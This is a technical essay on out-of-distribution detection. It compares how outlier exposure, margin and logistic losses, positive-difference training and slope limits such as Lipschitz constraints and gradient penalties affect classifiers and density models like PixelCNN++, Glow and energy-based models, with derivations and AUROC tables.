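A detector trained only on normal data doesn't learn which inputs to flag, so an obvious remedy is to train it on some outliers as well. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) applied this method, called outlier exposure, to both classifiers and density models. It used large collections of unrelated images or text as the training outliers, and tested the detectors on outliers from other collections. The classifiers learned to be unsure about the extra inputs, which means giving every class the same probability. The density models learned to give those inputs a low likelihood, but no exact value counts as low for a density.

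### A target for every outlier

A classifier with $k$ labels turns an input $x$ into $k$ probabilities $f_1(x), \ldots, f_k(x)$ that sum to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier and continue training it with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output, which equals $\log k$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Its minimum is therefore $\log k$, or 2.30 nats with ten labels, which it reaches when the classifier gives every label a probability of 10%. If the classifier gives one label 99.1% and each of the others 0.1%, the outlier term is 6.22 nats, so training can lower it by at most 3.9 nats. The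 gradient also shrinks as the output approaches uniform, because the derivative with respect to the network's raw score for label $c$ is $f_c(x) - 1/k$, which is zero when the output is uniform.

Every outlier has its own $k$ probabilities. Making the classifier unsure about one image takes no probability from any other, although the images do share the network's weights. Even an image that could belong to either collection has a sensible target. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the best possible classifier under this loss is

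$$f_y(x) = w(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{k}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the density of normal data and $q$ that of the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images. If an image is equally common in both collections, $w$ is then two thirds. If its label is also beyond doubt, the best classifier gives that label a probability of 70%.

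The resulting score reflects uncertainty about the label as well as about whether the image is an outlier, since a normal image with an ambiguous label also gets a low maximum probability. If test outliers came from the same distribution as the training outliers, $w(x)$ alone would be the better score.

### Why a density has no such target

The corresponding loss for a density model $p_\theta$ would be

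$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[-\log p_\theta(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

Halving the density at every outlier lowers the second term by $0.69\lambda$ nats, however low the density already was. The loss therefore has no minimum, and its gradient with respect to the log-density never shrinks. The same is true of a model that outputs probabilities, because the logarithm of a probability also goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero.

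A one-dimensional example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the normal data have mean 0 and variance 1, every outlier is at 5, and the model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and constants left out, the loss is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + 10\mu - 23}{4\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma.$$

At $\mu = -5$, the first term is $-12/\sigma^2$, so narrowing the Gaussian there sends the loss to minus infinity. Training therefore produces a spike at −5, where there are no outliers and hardly any normal data. The density at typical normal inputs also falls to zero, but the density at the outliers falls fast enough that the loss keeps decreasing. For this Gaussian, the loss can fall to minus infinity at any $\lambda$ above 1/26. With a more flexible model, this can happen at any positive $\lambda$, because the model can remove all density from the outliers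 while still fitting the normal data.

There is no natural finite target that would prevent this. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 raises the log-density of every 32×32 colour image by 17,035 nats, so no fixed number of nats can define "low". A uniform distribution could supply a target for integer pixels, at 8 bits per dimension, but none exists over unbounded inputs.

The other difference is that a density's total probability over all inputs is fixed at one, so probability removed from one place has to reappear somewhere else, and the outlier term doesn't determine where. The fixed total doesn't help with detection, because a model that gives photographs a high likelihood still has far more than enough probability left to give house numbers a high likelihood too.

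### How little normalisation forbids

There are $2^{24576}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. An image at 2 bits per dimension has a probability of $2^{-6144}$, so up to $2^{6144}$ images, about $10^{1850}$, can have this likelihood before their probabilities add up to more than 1. Photographs from CIFAR-10 typically score between 3 and 3.5 bits per dimension, so a density-based detector would rate all of these images as more normal than the training data.

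The SVHN collection contains about 630,000 images, or roughly $2^{19}$. Assigning all of them a likelihood of 2 bits per dimension would use only $2^{-6125}$ of the total probability. If a model reserved $2^{-100}$ of its probability for foreign images, it could fit $2^{6044}$ of them at 2 bits per dimension, and the log-likelihood of normal data would fall by less than $10^{-30}$ nats. Normalisation therefore hardly limits the likelihood of images that anyone would want to detect. It does force a model to give almost every possible image a very low likelihood, but almost all of those images look like television static.

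Training outliers cover almost none of this space. Hendrycks and colleagues drew theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of about $2^{26}$ small pictures from the web. A model could give every one of them a probability of zero and still give 2 bits per dimension to nearly $2^{6144}$ others. Outlier exposure can therefore work only if the network generalises from training outliers to unseen ones. The count shows that normalisation can't substitute for this generalisation, but classifiers need to generalise too, so it doesn't by itself explain why a density model should do worse.

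A model can also spread some probability over all images with very little loss of log-likelihood. Replacing a trained model $p$ with $0.99p + 0.01u$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution, lowers the log-likelihood of any image by at most $-\ln 0.99$, or 0.01 nats. Theis and colleagues give a more extreme example, a mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise. It produces noise 99 times out of 100, yet its log-likelihood is at most $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats lower than the good model's, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.002 bits per dimension.

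Mixing in a uniform density sets a floor on likelihood, at slightly over 8 bits per dimension, but leaves a house number at 2.4 bits where it was. To lower the house number's likelihood, the model also has to withdraw its own density from such images until only the uniform component is left. If someone could mark every foreign image in advance, this too would lose almost no likelihood on the training data, because the density could match the trained model on photographs and the uniform density elsewhere.

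The difficulty is learning where the density should be low. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a density that is high on slightly noisy faces and one that is high on smooth images of every kind can fit the same training faces equally well. Adding outliers to the training can favour the first, but how far their effect extends depends on the network. Limiting how steeply the density can change would at least extend that effect to inputs very close to each outlier.

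### The margin loss

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the bottomless loss by comparing each outlier with a normal image. Their loss for such a pair is

$$\max\{0,\; m - \log p_\theta(x_{\text{normal}}) + \log p_\theta(x_{\text{outlier}})\},$$

which is zero once the outlier's log-likelihood is at least $m$ below that of the normal image. They set the margin $m$ to the number of pixels. For a 32 by 32 image this is 1,024, or 0.48 bits per dimension if the log-likelihoods are in nats.

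A change of units adds the same constant to both log-densities, so the difference between them stays the same, but a nonlinear change of coordinates alters the difference because the correction varies from image to image. The size of the margin also has to be chosen. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) chose 100 for a flow over 128 learned features in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*. Because the loss compares normal images and outliers in pairs, it is zero for all pairs only when every training outlier is at least a full margin below the least likely normal image.

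The image experiments used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed, as the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the density model, the autoregressive PixelCNN++, in the ordinary way and then for two more passes with the margin loss. The classifier's anomaly score was the negative of its highest label probability. They tested both detectors on the same eight kinds of outlier. The table gives AUROCs before and after outlier exposure.

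| Test outliers | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | PixelCNN++, before | PixelCNN++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian static | 94.7% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Static of extreme values only | 79.9% | 99.8% | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 94.5% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.8% | 96.2% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
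| LSUN (scenes) | 89.1% | 97.6% | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Mean | 89.3% | 97.8% | 65.8% | 83.7% |

Outlier exposure raised PixelCNN++'s average score by more points than the classifier's, but PixelCNN++ started further from 100%. Outlier exposure removed 79% of the classifier's average shortfall from 100% and 52% of PixelCNN++'s. On SVHN, PixelCNN++ rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, which ends the likelihood inversion but does not produce a usable detector. A threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers would also flag 87% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 5% for the classifier.

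The row for static with only extreme values is the most informative. The training outliers were Tiny Images, which are pictures from the web, so neither model was trained on such noise. The classifier's AUROC still rose to 99.8%, while PixelCNN++ stayed close to chance. Training on Tiny Images therefore helped the classifier detect a very different kind of outlier but did little for the density model.

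### A loss borrowed from binary classification

Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained much better results from a density with a different outlier loss. They used two Glow models, one trained on the broad Tiny Images collection, with density $p_g$, and one on the normal data, with density $p_{\text{in}}$. The second model's extra loss for a Tiny image $x$ is

$$-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x)}{T}\right),$$

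where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. This is the loss of a two-way classifier whose score is the difference between the two log-densities.

"Low" here means low compared with the general model's density at the same image. This comparison is a ratio of two densities at the same point, so, unlike the margin, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Schirrmeister and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000. The loss is then $0.69\lambda$ when the two densities are equal, $0.31\lambda$ when $\log p_{\text{in}}$ is 1,000 nats lower than the general model's log density, and $0.05\lambda$ when it is 3,000 nats lower.

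The downward pressure on outliers' likelihoods weakens but never quite stops, and some outliers reached a log-likelihood of minus infinity during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues regard this value as correct for a true outlier, but a computer can't train on it. They dropped such images from each batch, and skipped the batch if that would have removed more than three quarters of it.

The next table compares this loss with the margin loss on the three outlier collections that both groups used. All the density models are scored by their plain likelihood. The figures for PixelCNN++ and the classifier come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

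| Detector for CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, no outliers in training | 8.8% | 51.7% | 69.3% | 43.3% |
| PixelCNN++, margin loss | 75.8% | 68.5% | 90.9% | 78.4% |
| Glow, margin loss | 84.2% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Glow, logistic loss | 95.5% | 84.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Classifier, uniform target | 98.4% | 93.3% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

With the margin loss, Glow is 17 points behind the classifier on average. Switching to the logistic loss recovers 12 of those points, so most of the classifier's lead in these tests came from the form of the loss, not from a density being unable to learn from outliers. Glows trained with the margin loss became worse at detection late in training, so a shorter run might have scored higher and narrowed the gap between the two losses.

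Some of the remaining gap probably comes from labels, which the classifier had and this Glow didn't. When Schirrmeister and colleagues gave Glow the labels and scored images by the part of the likelihood from the network's final stage, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 85.4% to 88.3%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the exact target matters little for classifiers too. They compared the uniform target with an extra "background" label for outliers, and with a two-way discriminator that shares a network with an ordinary classifier. Trained in the same way, these methods performed about equally well. So did a method that uses the classifier's energy $E(x)$. Training pushes $E$ below one fixed level $m_{\text{in}}$ on normal data and above another level $m_{\text{out}}$ on outliers, and the best solution is

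$$-E(x) = w(x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}.$$

Although an energy looks like an unnormalised log-density, this training does not require $e^{-E(x)}$ to describe how common $x$ is. The energy can therefore have a finite target for every input. The result is a rescaled version of $w(x)$, the probability that $x$ is normal.

### Continuous values or many variables

Densities differ from label distributions in being continuous and in describing thousands of variables jointly. PixelCNN++ has only the second property, because its pixel values are discrete, yet it gained much less from outlier exposure than the classifier did. Glow is continuous, and with the same margin loss its average result was within about a point of PixelCNN++'s, although the two were trained for very different lengths of time. These results give little sign that continuity made detection harder.

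Both models add up 3,072 terms to score an image. To lower an outlier's log-likelihood by 1,024 nats, a model has to predict each of the image's values a third of a nat worse on average. The local patterns in an outlier are much like those in normal photographs, so the network has to detect that the content is foreign and then make its predictions of ordinary edges and smooth patches worse. A classifier's outlier loss acts on a single set of ten probabilities, which already depends mostly on content.

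Language models are a useful further test because they also predict long sequences of discrete values. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two on Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, and used text from Wikipedia as the training outliers. The test outliers were five kinds of web text, including emails and product reviews, so the results can't be compared directly with those for images. Training on the outliers raised the average AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2% for a model that predicts words, and from 77.5% to 86.3% for one that predicts characters.

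The success with text shows that a joint distribution over many variables can learn to be low on unfamiliar outliers. But these models didn't use the margin loss. They were trained to predict a uniform distribution over the next word or character at each position in an outlier text. An autoregressive model is in effect a chain of classifiers, and the probabilities for each prediction sum to one given the preceding text. The model can therefore reach the uniform target at every step, as a classifier can, because spreading probability evenly after an unfamiliar opening doesn't take any from the predictions after a familiar one.

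PixelCNN++ could also be trained to make uniform predictions on outliers. These would give an outlier 8 bits per dimension, compared with about 3 for a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such experiment, so we can't use their results to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using text rather than images.

The two language models had the same loss and the same sources of text, and both predict discrete values, but the character model still performed far worse after outlier exposure. With a threshold that catches 90% of the outliers, it flagged 89% of normal sequences, against 1% for the word model. One plausible reason is that much of the likelihood of a character sequence comes from spelling, which all English text shares, just as photographs and house numbers share smooth patches. Another is that the character model judged only 150 characters at a time, less than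 half as much text as the word model's 70 words.

A density over continuous inputs has no fixed scale, and if the inputs are unbounded, there is no uniform distribution over them. In these experiments, though, the form of the loss and the weight given to local detail appear to matter more.

### Clamping and the positive difference

The bottomless loss can also be kept and simply cut off. Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection*, start from the density loss above with $\lambda = 1$ and combine its two averages into one integral:

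$$-\int \log p_\theta(x)\,[p(x) - q(x)]\,dx.$$

Where normal data are denser than the training outliers, the bracket is positive and the integral acts like ordinary maximum likelihood for the difference $p - q$. Where outliers are denser, it pushes the model's density towards zero. The result is the *positive difference distribution*,

$$\bar p(x) = C\,\max\{p(x) - q(x),\, 0\},$$

with $C$ chosen so that the total is 1.

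Suppose three possible inputs have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the normal data and 10%, 20% and 70% among the training outliers. The differences are 40, 10 and −50 percentage points, so the model learns probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%. The detector would then flag the third input every time, even though it makes up a fifth of the normal data. The method therefore needs outliers spread broadly enough that the normal density $p$ exceeds the outlier density $q$ wherever normal data occur.

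Strictly, the third input sends the loss to minus infinity whatever the model does with the other two, so the formula describes a minimum only if the loss is bounded below. Schmier and colleagues clamp the loss, so once an outlier's log-density is below a threshold $\epsilon$, lowering it further doesn't reduce the loss.

The right $\epsilon$ depends on the scale of the log-densities. A threshold of 0 worked well for their flow, which models 128 features from a pretrained image network. In a one-dimensional test with a standard Gaussian as the normal data, the same threshold switched the outlier term off, because that Gaussian's log-density never exceeds −0.92 and the outliers were below the threshold from the start. For new data, they recommend training an ordinary flow first and setting $\epsilon$ from the log-densities it gives to normal inputs. Within a sensible range, the choice mattered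 little. With photographs of cats as the normal data, four thresholds gave the same AUROC, about 93%.

The difference has a practical advantage when normal images have slipped into the outlier collection. If a share $1-\mu$ of that collection is really normal data, then

$$p - [(1-\mu)p + \mu q] = \mu(p - q),$$

and the factor $\mu$ disappears when the density is normalised. In an experiment with horses as the normal class, performance hardly changed even when nine tenths of the "outliers" were horses.

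With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and ImageNet as the training outliers, an ordinary flow on these features had an AUROC of 65.4% against SVHN. The AUROC was 65.0% with the margin loss and 90.3% with the positive difference. But the features account for much of this result. Schmier and colleagues also scored images by their distance to the nearest normal examples in the same feature space, without training on any outliers. This simple method reached 89.6% against SVHN and averaged 91.1% over SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, compared with an average of 91.5% for the positive difference.

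Applied directly to pixels with Glow, the method still beat an ordinary flow, but training was unstable.

### Which outliers to train on

The variety of the training outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues used only 50,000 Tiny Images, detection was almost as good as with the larger set. Training on normal images with added noise did not help a classifier detect new outliers, because it memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic fakes, raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real pictures raised it to 97.2%.

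Training on a narrow set of outliers can even make detection worse. Schmier and colleagues trained a detector with deer as the normal class and horses as the only outliers. Its AUROC against the other animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 was 93%, compared with 96.7% when the outliers came from ImageNet. An ordinary flow trained without outliers scored slightly above 93%.

Mantegazza and colleagues used real anomalies, such as puddles and open doors, seen by a robot patrolling corridors. The margin loss raised their flow's AUROC from 73% to 80%, and 64 anomalous frames were enough to raise it to 75%. Most of the gain was on kinds of anomaly that had appeared in training.

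Their study also reverses the usual ranking. A classifier trained to be unsure about the same anomalies reached only 55%. Its labels were the three environments the robot had driven in, and a puddle on the floor doesn't make a corridor harder to recognise. A classifier's uncertainty is a good signal only when its labels are related to what makes an input anomalous.

Training an energy-based model raises the energy at the model's own samples, which serve as negative examples. This effect stops once the samples match the data. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) reports that such models detect outliers better than VAEs, PixelCNN++ and Glow, and attributes the others' failure on simple images to inductive bias. The counting example suggests a limit to this approach. If house numbers hold only $2^{-6125}$ of the probability, exact sampling will never produce one, so training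 can't correct their density directly. The paper's sampler starts from points that the model reconstructs well, which have a high density even early in training, so it might reach places that exact sampling would miss.

Several methods since 2025 try to create outliers. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that outlier exposure relies too heavily on natural outlier data, and generates artificial outliers to train a classifier instead. It still describes finding varied, representative outliers as a key challenge. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines street scenes with general photographs from COCO to train a system that labels every pixel. The system passes the results to both a flow and a classifier-based branch.

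*Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) takes the distribution of log-likelihoods that a model gives to normal data, shifts it downwards, and generates inputs to match, while preserving the variety of inputs at each likelihood level. These outliers therefore tend to be less likely than normal data. They may be useful for teaching a classifier where normal data end, but they leave out the simple images that density detectors miss, which have a higher likelihood than the training data.

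## Penalising densities that change too steeply

Besides spreading the effect of each training outlier to nearby images, a limit on how steeply a density can change might flatten the narrow spikes of high density that hold almost no probability. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$ on the log-density:

$$|\log p(x) - \log p(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Here $\|x-y\|$ is the straight-line distance between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum moves an image by one unit, so $L$ is in nats per unit.

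### How to limit the slope

A *gradient penalty* adds the steepness of the log-density to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\|\big].$$

Backpropagation first computes the derivatives of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to the pixels. A second pass then differentiates the length of that gradient with respect to the network's weights. This double backpropagation slows each training step. The method also works for energy-based models, because the unknown normalising constant doesn't depend on $x$, so $\nabla_x \log p = -\nabla_x E$. The penalty applies only at the images used in training, so the density may still change steeply elsewhere.

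*Spectral normalisation* limits the slope everywhere. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma(W)$, and common activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch them at all. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is therefore at most the product of their $\sigma$s, and dividing each matrix by its own $\sigma$ brings that product down to 1. To avoid a full decomposition at every step, training keeps a vector $u$ for each layer and refines it:

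$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W v}{\|W v\|}, \qquad \sigma(W) \approx u^\top W v.$$

The weights change little between steps, so one refinement per step is usually enough.

*Lipschitz layers* have the limit built into their design. An invertible residual network computes $x + g(x)$ in each block and keeps the Lipschitz constant of $g$ below 1, so the block is invertible and stretches distances less than twofold. For a flow to assign its own typical samples 3 bits per dimension, it has to stretch space about 132-fold on average, which takes at least eight such blocks. Orthogonal layers preserve every distance. A flow made only of these could only rotate and shift its Gaussian, so other layers have to do the stretching.

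Neither design directly limits the slope of $\log p$, because that slope also depends on how quickly the stretching changes from place to place. The two invertible residual networks that Osada and colleagues tested still gave simpler images a higher latent density.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

Taking exponentials in the definition gives

$$p(y) \ge p(x)\,e^{-L\|y-x\|},$$

so the density can't fall quickly near the data. With $L = 2{,}700$, moving one unit away from a photograph worsens its score by at most 1.27 bits per dimension. This doesn't help detection, because a detector needs the density to fall quickly outside the normal data.

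The same inequality limits the height of a peak. If the density is high at $x$, it must still be fairly high around $x$, and the total probability can't exceed 1. In $D$ dimensions, a sphere of radius $r$ has surface area $D V_D r^{D-1}$, where $V_D$ is the volume of the unit ball. Integrating over all of unbounded space gives

$$1 \ge p(x)\int_0^\infty D V_D\, r^{D-1} e^{-Lr}\,dr = p(x)\,\frac{D!\,V_D}{L^D},$$

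and therefore

$$p(x) \le \frac{L^D}{D!\,V_D}.$$

In one dimension, $V_1 = 2$ and the cap is $L/2$. The density $\tfrac{L}{2}e^{-L|x|}$ reaches it at its peak.

For $D = 3{,}072$, an image can score $b$ bits per dimension only if $L$ is at least about $84.3 \times 2^{8-b}$. The table lists this minimum for round values of $b$ and for the scores from Nalisnick's Glow.

| Score (bits per dimension) | Example | Smallest possible $L$ |
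|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every image equally likely | 84 |
| 3.46 | CIFAR-10 test images | 1,960 |
| 3 | | 2,700 |
| 2.39 | SVHN | 4,120 |
| 2 | | 5,400 |
| 0.59 | One constant value throughout | 14,300 |

No useful model of photographs could satisfy a limit of 2,000, even though that limit would allow the average score of the photographs and exclude that of the house numbers.

### Why the cap rules out so little

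A density reaches the cap only at the top of a single peak proportional to $e^{-L\|x-x_0\|}$. Samples from that peak lie at an average distance of $D/L$ from its centre, so their average log-density is $D$ nats, or 1.44 bits per dimension, lower than at the top. For the samples themselves to average 3 bits per dimension, $L$ has to be about 7,300 instead of 2,700.

Data near a thin set need far steeper slopes. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $s_i$ in direction $i$, the density depends on the product of the $s_i$, but the average squared slope at its own samples is $\sum_i 1/s_i^2$, which the narrowest directions dominate. With $s_i = 0.01$ in every direction, samples average 3.4 bits per dimension and the slope there is about 5,500. If half the directions have $s_i = 0.1$ and the other half $0.001$, samples still average 3.4 bits per dimension, but the slope is about 39,000, or 19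 times the minimum that the cap implies. A width of 0.001 is realistic for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the noise from dequantisation has a standard deviation of 0.0011.

A limit loose enough for such data hardly restricts narrow spikes. If $L_{\min}$ is the smallest $L$ that allows a given peak, the inequality implies that the peak and its surroundings hold at least $(L_{\min}/L)^D$ of the total probability. This guaranteed share is 1 at $L = L_{\min}$, but it falls to $5 \times 10^{-14}$ if $L$ is 1% larger and to about $10^{-925}$ if $L$ is doubled. A slope limit that allows a model to fit photographs well therefore also allows it to assign high density to images of house numbers that it would never generate.

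The limit does not put the two collections in the right order either. The variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report imply that a random photograph and a random house number are about 19 units apart. At $L = 2{,}700$, their log-densities can therefore differ by about 50,000 nats in either direction, far more than Glow's average gap of 2,290 nats. Keeping the difference below 2,290 nats at that distance would require an $L$ of about 120, and no image could then score better than 7.5 bits per dimension. Even if every house number had a photograph half as far away, the best possible score would be 6.5 bits per dimension.

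The derivation assumes unbounded space, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. An all-black image sits at a corner of the allowed range, where only one in $2^{3072}$ directions leads to a valid image, so the cap there is one bit per dimension looser. The true density of dequantised data also has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it is constant within the cube around each integer image and jumps at the cube's faces. Any model with a slope limit therefore has to smooth these jumps.

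### Energy-based models with spectral normalisation

The best-known density models with a slope limit use it to stabilise training. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained an energy-based model on real images and on samples from Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image a small step towards lower energy and adds a little noise. Sharp changes in the energy's gradient made this process unstable, so they applied spectral normalisation to every layer and added a weak penalty on the size of the energies. Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, also presents spectral normalisation as a way to improve stability.

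The table gives their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Outliers | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Textures | 33% | 27% | 48% |
| Single-colour images | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| Mean | 47% | 42% | 62% |

The energy-based model no longer ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, but its score of 63% is weak, and the model still gives single-colour images a higher likelihood than photographs 70% of the time. All three models detect uniform noise perfectly. Without the uniform noise row, the means fall to 34%, 28% and 53%, so the energy-based model is barely better than guessing.

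Du and Mordatch suggest that the improvement comes from raising the energy of generated images, which removes false regions of high density, and from using an unrestricted network, which can evaluate the whole image at once. By contrast, an autoregressive model has to predict values in sequence, and a flow has to deform one connected Gaussian. Du and Mordatch do not attribute the improvement to smoothness.

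### Using labels to train the energy

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, added class labels. Adding the same number to all of a classifier's label scores $f_y(x)$ leaves its predictions unchanged, and their joint energy-based model, JEM, uses this spare degree of freedom to represent the density:

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} - \log Z.$$

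Training combines the usual classification loss with the energy-based loss for $p(x)$, with no slope penalty. The model's AUROC was 67% against SVHN, where Du and Mordatch's model scored 63%, and 67% against CIFAR-100, where theirs scored 50%. However, training runs often diverged. Grathwohl and colleagues note that regularisers such as Du and Mordatch's can make training more stable, but their effect on the final model is unclear.

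A limit on the energy's slope is also a poor guide to how steep the density fitted by such training is. Exact Langevin sampling from $e^{-E}$ pairs noise of variance $\lambda$ with a step of $\lambda/2$ times the gradient. JEM's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the step should be 0.00005 times the gradient, but JEM uses 1 times the gradient. The sampler therefore behaves roughly as if the log-density were $-20{,}000E$, so even a gently sloping energy can correspond to a very steep density. This scaling doesn't affect the detector, because multiplying every energy by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged.

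Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, changed how the energy is computed. Their model, GMMC, fixes one point $\mu_y$ in feature space for each class before training and sets

$$E(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\|\phi(x) - \mu_y\|^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the image and $\gamma$ sets the width of each class. The log-density is high only when the features lie near one of these points. Its AUROC rose to 84% against both SVHN and CIFAR-100. GMMC used the same type of network as JEM and the same labels, but it also had a different loss and a larger store of generated images, so the form of the energy may not explain the whole gain.

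### Approximate mass

Grathwohl and colleagues also proposed scoring inputs by the slope itself. Their *approximate mass* score is

$$s(x) = -\left\|\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}\right\|,$$

where a higher score means more normal. They reason that if a point has high density but little probability around it, the density must change rapidly there, so the gradient should be long.

The argument fails at the centre of a standard Gaussian, the usual example of such a point. The gradient of the log-density has length $\|x\|$, which is zero at the centre and about 55 at a typical sample in 3,072 dimensions, so the centre gets the best possible score. For this distribution, approximate mass ranks inputs exactly as likelihood does, so outliers drawn with half the standard deviation still score better than in-distribution data. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however little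 probability the peak contains.

In experiments the score did better than this example suggests, but not consistently. The table compares it with likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | SVHN, likelihood | SVHN, approximate mass | CelebA, likelihood | CelebA, approximate mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 5% | 95% | 57% | 29% |
| Glow with class labels | 7% | 47% | 53% | 59% |
| Energy-based model with spectral normalisation | 63% | 84% | 70% | 66% |
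| JEM | 67% | 83% | 75% | 79% |
| GMMC | 84% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

The score corrects Glow's inversion on SVHN but creates one on CelebA. It improves the energy-based models mostly on SVHN. JEM's network reaches 93% on SVHN when it is trained as an ordinary classifier and scored by its highest label probability, so the labels are more useful there without a density. The same classifier reaches only 62% on CelebA.

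### Training a flow to have small gradients

In *Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chali, Kucher and colleagues tracked this score while training a RealNVP on CIFAR-10. After 60 passes through the data, images of house numbers had larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images, as the theory predicts. After 100 passes, the order had reversed. They then trained using the gradient penalty with $\alpha = 2$ and scored inputs by approximate mass.

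| Normal data and outliers | Ordinary training | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.08% | 96.9% |

The rise in AUROC from 0.08% to 96.9% is a smaller improvement than it looks, because a score of 0.08% means that the ordinary flow already separated the two collections almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Flipping the sign of its score would have given an AUROC of 99.92%. The penalty makes the direction predictable, which is still valuable because a user without examples of outliers can't know when to flip the sign.

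Chali and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting that the likelihood doesn't reveal, but a good fit could also produce it. In a direction where normal data have standard deviation $s$, the log-density of a well-fitted Gaussian has an average squared slope of $1/s^2$ on normal data and only a quarter of that on outliers with half the spread. As a model learns the narrow directions more precisely, they dominate the gradient, and smooth images vary little in those directions. House numbers would then have the shorter gradients even if the model generalised perfectly to new photographs.

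The penalty works against such precision. Suppose the data are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ dimensions and the model is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. To a close approximation, the penalised loss is lowest when

$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{2\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

For $\alpha = 2$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $D = 3{,}072$, this gives $\tau = 0.029$, nearly three times the true width, and worsens the average score by about 0.9 bits per dimension. The wider Gaussian still ranks its centre as the most normal point, so the smoothing doesn't improve detection in this example. A flow is more flexible and can flatten the density at the training photographs while leaving it steep elsewhere, which helps a detector based on gradient length. Since the penalty trains the anomaly score itself to be low on normal data, the good AUROCs don't show that the likelihood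 now ranks photographs above house numbers.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the penalised flow averaged 97.0% over test sets that included textures, traffic signs, scenes, animals and plants. The strongest competing method, a classifier trained with an energy loss, averaged 84.0% over all the benchmarks, including those for FashionMNIST. However, its training outliers came only from SVHN or MNIST. Similar classifiers trained on a broad set of outliers exceed 97% in other CIFAR-10 tests, so this comparison probably overstates the flow's lead.

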